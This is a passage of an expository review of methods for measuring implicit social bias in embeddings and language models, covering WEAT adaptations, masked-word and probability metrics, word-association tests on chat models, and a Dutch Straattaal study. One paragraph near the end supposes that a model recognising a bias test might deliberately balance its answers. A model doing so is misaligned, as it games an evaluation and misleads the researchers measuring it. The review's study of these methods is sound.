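May and colleagues warned against inferring from these results that the contextual models are less biased, because some of the results contradicted one another. The tests of mathematics against arts and science against arts have lists of the same length and should behave alike. Their p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14 with BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 with GPT. May and colleagues concluded that these encoders may not represent each word list as one coherent category, and that cosine similarity may not suit their vectors. They therefore treated a null result as uninformative.

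The templates also distort the significance test. With averaged GloVe vectors, the race effect fell from 1.41 for single words to 0.52 for sentences but remained significant. Each name appears in several sentences, and the permutation test regroups the sentences as if they were independent. Adding templates can therefore lower the p-value without adding any names.

In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) ran 92 tests using both whole-sentence vectors and the vectors of individual words within their sentences. Using word vectors brings the test closer to the WEAT, but the researcher still has to choose the sentence.

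### Random contexts

Guo and Caliskan avoided that choice in 2021 with the CEAT, their version of the WEAT for words in sentences. For each word, it draws a random Reddit comment that contains the word and takes the vector from that context. It then computes an ordinary WEAT effect size. According to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), the standard version repeats this 10,000 times and pools the results with a random-effects model, a method from meta-analysis:

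combined effect size = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ

Here dᵢ is the effect size from one draw, and vᵢ is its weight. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) explains that vᵢ is the inverse of the sum of the variance within that draw and the variance between draws, so draws with less variance get more weight.

The spread of the 10,000 effect sizes shows how much an association depends on context. The pooled p-value is less useful because the draws all use the same words and the same model, whereas a meta-analysis normally combines separate studies. More draws can therefore make a tiny effect significant without showing that it holds for other words. The score also depends on which Reddit comments mention the names. If comments that mention one group's names are more often hostile, the vectors will reflect that hostility from the surrounding words, even if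 the model treats the names alike in neutral sentences.

### Masked words

BERT learned from text by predicting missing words. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used these predictions in place of cosines. To test *programmer*, they looked up the probability of *he* in "___ is a programmer". They divided it by the probability of *he* in "___ is a ___", to correct for how often BERT predicts *he* anyway:

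association of *he* with *programmer* = log [ P(*he* | ___ is a programmer) / P(*he* | ___ is a ___) ]

The bias score is this value for *he* minus the value for *she*. Suppose that adding *programmer* raises the probability of *he* from 0.20 to 0.30 and lowers that of *she* from 0.10 to 0.05. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is log 1.5 − log 0.5, or 1.10. In their critical review *Mind Your Bias* (2022), Husse and Spitz call this the most substantial change among the WEAT adaptations they examined.

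The table compares it with the WEAT on five of the original tests. An asterisk marks p < 0.01.

| Test | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | Masked-word score on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| Race | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Career, family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Mathematics, arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Science, arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

Kurita and colleagues concluded that their score was more sensitive than the WEAT. On race, however, the WEAT effect was larger than theirs but not significant. BERT's vocabulary contained only five of the African American names, so the WEAT had very few names to regroup. Their test instead regrouped the much longer lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Part of its advantage therefore comes from the number of words, although the career and family effect was also more than twice as large with their score.

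For the new test, Kurita and colleagues also replaced the names with words such as *he*, *women*, *black* and *white*, because many of the names made the template sentences ungrammatical. The comparison of Wikipedia sentences showed that naming a group can give a different result from using its members' first names, so the two race tests do not measure quite the same thing.

Even after the scores were divided by the general probability of *he*, BERT still favoured *he* for most traits. Of 234 positive traits, 80% were closer to *he* than to *she*, as were 79% of 292 negative traits. A preference this general is weak evidence of stereotypes about particular traits.

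To validate the score, Kurita and colleagues used BERT in a system that decides whom a pronoun refers to. The system was more likely to link a female pronoun to neither of the two people named when the passage's topics leaned more male. Kurita and colleagues describe this relationship as high, but the correlation was only 0.21.

### Relative probabilities

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, returned to word probabilities for models that write text from left to right. Their Relative Probability Association Metric gives a model a prompt such as "These words are associated: man and", then reads off its score for each attribute word as the next word. It turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the attribute words alone:

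p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / Σu exp(z(u, t))

Here z(v, t) is the model's score for attribute word v after target word t, and the sum runs over all the attribute words in the test. These relative probabilities replace the cosines in the WEAT formula. They stay the same if a target word makes *algebra*, *poetry* and every other attribute word ten times as likely. With one GPT-2 prompt, correcting for such overall shifts raised the correlation between the metric and people's ratings of how pleasant words are from 0.02 to 0.85.

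The metric gave a positive effect on all ten original WEATs in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct. The best earlier method had an F1 score of 0.82 on GPT-2, which corresponds to seven out of ten. But people are known to have the association in all ten tests. A measure that wrongly found associations everywhere would also score ten out of ten, so the metric also needs to be tested on cases where the correct effect is zero.

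Hodel and colleagues chose their prompts by testing variations of them on GPT-2, with the same WEAT lists and with human ratings of words. The GPT-2 results therefore partly reflect how well they searched for prompts. The Mistral results are better evidence because the researchers had not tuned the prompts on those models.

The claim that the metric predicts "downstream" behaviour is based on pleasantness ratings and film reviews. Mistral 7B Instruct rated 398 words from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at 0.73 with the metric. They correlated at 0.89 with ratings that people gave the same words in the 1980s, so the human ratings predicted the model's answers better than the metric did. None of these tasks compared how a system treats different groups of people, so the results do not overturn the finding by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that WEAT scores are weakly linked to unequal performance.

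RPAM has the practical advantage that a model cannot refuse the test, because the researcher reads probabilities instead of answers. But researchers cannot use it on some closed models, including GPT-4, because companies do not publish the necessary probabilities.

### Asking a chat model to sort words

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that needs only a model's answers. A prompt gives the model two names, such as *Julia* and *Ben*, and a shuffled list of words, such as *wedding* and *office*. The model has to write one of the names after each word. Later papers call this the LLM Word Association Test.

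The score is the sum of two proportions minus 1, so it runs from −1 to 1. In one example, GPT-4 sorted school subjects between *boy* and *girl*. It gave five of seven humanities subjects to *girl* and five of seven sciences to *boy*, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

When the answers are less symmetrical, the score depends on which total the word counts are divided by. Bai and colleagues give a formula that divides by the number of words assigned to each name, but their worked example divides by the number of words in each category. If *Julia* gets three of seven wedding words and *Ben* gets six of seven office words, the formula gives a score of 0.35 and the example's method gives 0.29. If *Ben* gets every word, the formula divides zero by zero, while the example's method gives 0. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes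 the method that divides by category size.

Bai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They used 33,600 prompts on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models' answers showed bias for all but two of the stereotypes, those involving Asian and Hispanic names. The average score was about 0.42 standard deviations above zero.

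Given *black* and *white* in the word test, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to *white* and all eight unpleasant words to *black*. It had seemed almost unbiased on older benchmarks. For instance, when a question did not contain enough information to choose between two people, it correctly answered "not enough info" 98% of the time.

Unlike the IAT, the standard prompt in that example does not make clear that *black* and *white* refer to people, and the two words have long symbolised evil and good. The scores were lower, though still above zero, when the prompts used African names. The strongest racial result may therefore partly reflect the symbolism of the colours.

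More importantly, an IAT makes everyone follow both pairings and compares their performance, whereas the model here produces whichever pairing it favours and never has to put *wedding* with *Ben*. A person would do much the same if simply asked which words go with which name. *Could you be wrong* (2025) points out that the bias counts as implicit partly because the prompt asks only for the pairings. Bai and colleagues use "implicit" to mean indirectly measured, and they caution against comparing their scores with IAT scores.

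Because the model sees the whole list at once, it can also split the words into two obvious groups and give one group to each name. A score of 1 then shows that the model applied the stereotype consistently, but the association may still be weak, since even a slight preference could decide which group goes to which name.

### From sorting words to making decisions

Bai and colleagues also built a decision task in which the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each a role. In one version, Julia and Ben are a married couple, and the model decides who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models made stereotypical assignments more than half the time on average, but the effect was weaker than in the word test, at about 0.22 standard deviations. The models refused about a fifth of these tasks. Leaving out refusals could raise or lower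 the average, depending on what the models would otherwise have answered.

To test whether word associations predict decisions, the researchers gave GPT-4 both tasks in one prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. However, GPT-4's answers to the first task were still in its context when it did the second. After pairing *wedding* with *Julia*, it might have assigned her the wedding workshop just to stay consistent. Running the two tasks separately, or inserting a reversed word list before the decision, would help to rule this out.

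GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions better than embedding scores did. But the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, so the comparison does not show how well GPT-4's own embeddings would have predicted those decisions.

GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it had to choose between two. It said yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, and 100% of the time when asked about the humanities. If one student must take science and the other humanities, that modest gap can become a consistent preference for the man as the scientist. Results from such forced choices are useful for understanding rankings and shortlists, where applicants are compared, but less informative about systems that assess each applicant alone.

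### Model size, refusals and reasoning

Later studies applied the word test to new groups and settings. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with *transgender* and positive ones with *cisgender*. In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud (2025) ran the test on GPT-4 in five languages. They call the result a "D-score", although it involves no response times. They also translated the word lists by machine, which risks the problems with grammatical gender and unnatural wording that affected the Spanish WEAT.

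A medical study, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 tests, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Because scores cannot exceed 1, a spread that large means some answers went against the stereotype. DeepSeek-Chat (0.47) and GPT-4o (0.45) scored higher than the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B (0.22). The study suggests that more capable models may learn deeper stereotypes, but they may also just be better at the task. A weak model that cannot match related words will sort them almost at random and score near zero, whatever it has learned about social groups.

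Recognising the prompt as a test of bias could have the opposite effect, because the model might then refuse or deliberately balance its answers. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have more opportunity to do so. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, reasoning lowered scores on the word test by up to 91% in some settings. The associations learned in training were presumably still there, so the score measures how a model answers as well as what it has learned. Users would still benefit if the model reasoned in the same way about their requests.

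Lee and Lai (2025) counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces before its answer, as a stand-in for reaction time. Among tests for chat models, this comes closest to the IAT's original idea that pairings take more work when they conflict with an association. But a model might also produce more tokens because its reasoning covers whether the task is offensive or why it will not rely on a stereotype. People taking an IAT usually respond in under a second, which leaves little time for such deliberation. A high token count is therefore good evidence of conflict only if the researcher has checked what the extra text contains.

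### Bringing back the conflict

*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) restored the IAT's two opposing pairings. Each trial gave the model one word and two options, labeled A and B, and the model had to choose one. In half of the trials, the options were pairs such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". The correct answer for *salary* was the option containing *Career*. In the other half, the options were "Male + Family" and "Female + Career", so the correct answer for *salary* went against the stereotype.

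This test has right answers, so the researchers measured interference as the drop in accuracy when the pairings ran against the stereotype. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on associations of gender with career and with science. Each model answered 80 trials per pairing, for a total of 960 across the three models. The last column of the table gives the drop as a number of words out of 80.

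| Model | Test | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval | Equivalent in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Career | 8.6 | 2.6 to 17.3 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Science | 2.0 | 0.3 to 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Career | 1.7 | 0.2 to 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Science | 0.2 | −0.2 to 1.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | Career | 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | Science | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 |

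Only the first result is large, and it amounts to about seven extra mistakes. Shuffling the labels of the two pairings made the effect disappear, so the mistakes depended on the pairing. The researchers did not compare the scores with any other behaviour of the models, so it is unknown whether interference of this size matters outside the test.

The near-zero results for GPT-5 are harder to interpret. People in an IAT reveal their associations mainly through speed, and with unlimited time they too would get almost everything right. If the task is easy for a model, it may show no interference even if it has learned the association. Cohen and Kincaid therefore describe these results as a lack of detectable interference rather than proof of neutrality. All three models ran on their default settings, which may have affected the ranking because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason before they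 answer, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 does so only on request.

Cohen and Kincaid used the "two stages" of the title to separate refusals from mistakes. They first estimated how often each model gave a valid answer, then measured interference among the valid answers only. Their statistical model estimated GPT-5's rate of valid answers at about 98%, but the observed rate was 75 out of 80, or 94%, in every condition. The estimate is probably higher because it describes a typical word, while a few unusual words caused most of the failures.

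The failures were equally common with both pairings, so GPT-5 was not avoiding the pairings that go against the stereotype. But if it would have answered all five missing words wrongly with those pairings and correctly with the others, its drop in accuracy would have been about six points. This case is extreme, but it shows that the interval for GPT-5 understates the uncertainty about how it would have answered them.

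### Giving people the models' test

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) used closely matched tasks to test whether people and models associate Straattaal with migrants. Straattaal ("street language") is an urban variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English.

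In an ordinary IAT, 83 Dutch speakers sorted Straattaal words such as *doekoe* (money), their standard Dutch equivalents, and names such as *Samira* and *Martijn*. The average D score was 0.99, which indicates a strong association between Straattaal and names that suggest a migration background. Many participants may have found both the Straattaal words and these names less familiar, so sorting by familiarity could account for part of the score.

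Seven models took the word association test with 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents. People and models also rated Straattaal and standard Dutch directly on scales from 0 to 100. In the table, a positive rating gap means respondents linked Straattaal more with migrants, or judged it more negatively, than standard Dutch.

| Respondents | Word test score | Rating gap, migration | Rating gap, negative judgement |
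|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 | 29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 | −10 |
| People | 0.84 | 45 | 44 |

Most of the models linked Straattaal with migrants about as strongly as people did, but rated it much less harshly. This is partly because a third of the rating prompts told the model to answer as a Straattaal user, and those answers rated Straattaal above standard Dutch. The link with migrants may largely reflect accurate knowledge of who speaks Straattaal.

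The models could produce the association without understanding the words. When Oldenhof and colleagues kept only the words that each model could paraphrase correctly, the scores fell slightly. The models may have assigned some unfamiliar words to *Samira* because the spelling did not look Dutch.

The human score on the word test comes from a separate group of 40 people, who each took it four times with six Straattaal words. In 100 of the 160 tests, the person assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other name. Oldenhof and colleagues infer that people had spotted the two categories and deliberately applied a rule rather than responding automatically. In people, the test therefore works like an indirect questionnaire. This is the best evidence so far against describing a model's score on it as implicit bias in the psychological sense.

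The correlations between tasks seem to support the same conclusion. People's IAT scores correlated at only 0.19 with their ratings of the migration link, while the models' word test scores correlated at 0.58 with the models' ratings. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the two tasks draw on separate automatic and deliberate processes in people, but on the same learned associations in a model.

But the two correlations are not comparable. Nearly all the individuals in the human study had strong associations, which left little variation to correlate. The model correlation is across seven models given different instructions, some of which told them to answer as a Straattaal user or as a non-user. Those instructions shifted the answers in both tasks, which would by itself produce a correlation.

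*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* compares people with models in another way. Both give words they associate with a cue, and a program links these words into a network and simulates semantic priming within it. This method drops the IAT's paired categories, but the purpose of the test is harder to recognise because it doesn't present two names and two obvious groups of words.

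The Straattaal study also gives a reason to doubt that the word test meets Lin's requirement of measurement invariance. Naming the language varieties and ethnic groups in the prompt raised the models' word test scores by 0.36 on average but had no effect on people's scores. Many of the people already had the maximum score, so their scores could not rise, but the new wording clearly changed the task for the models.
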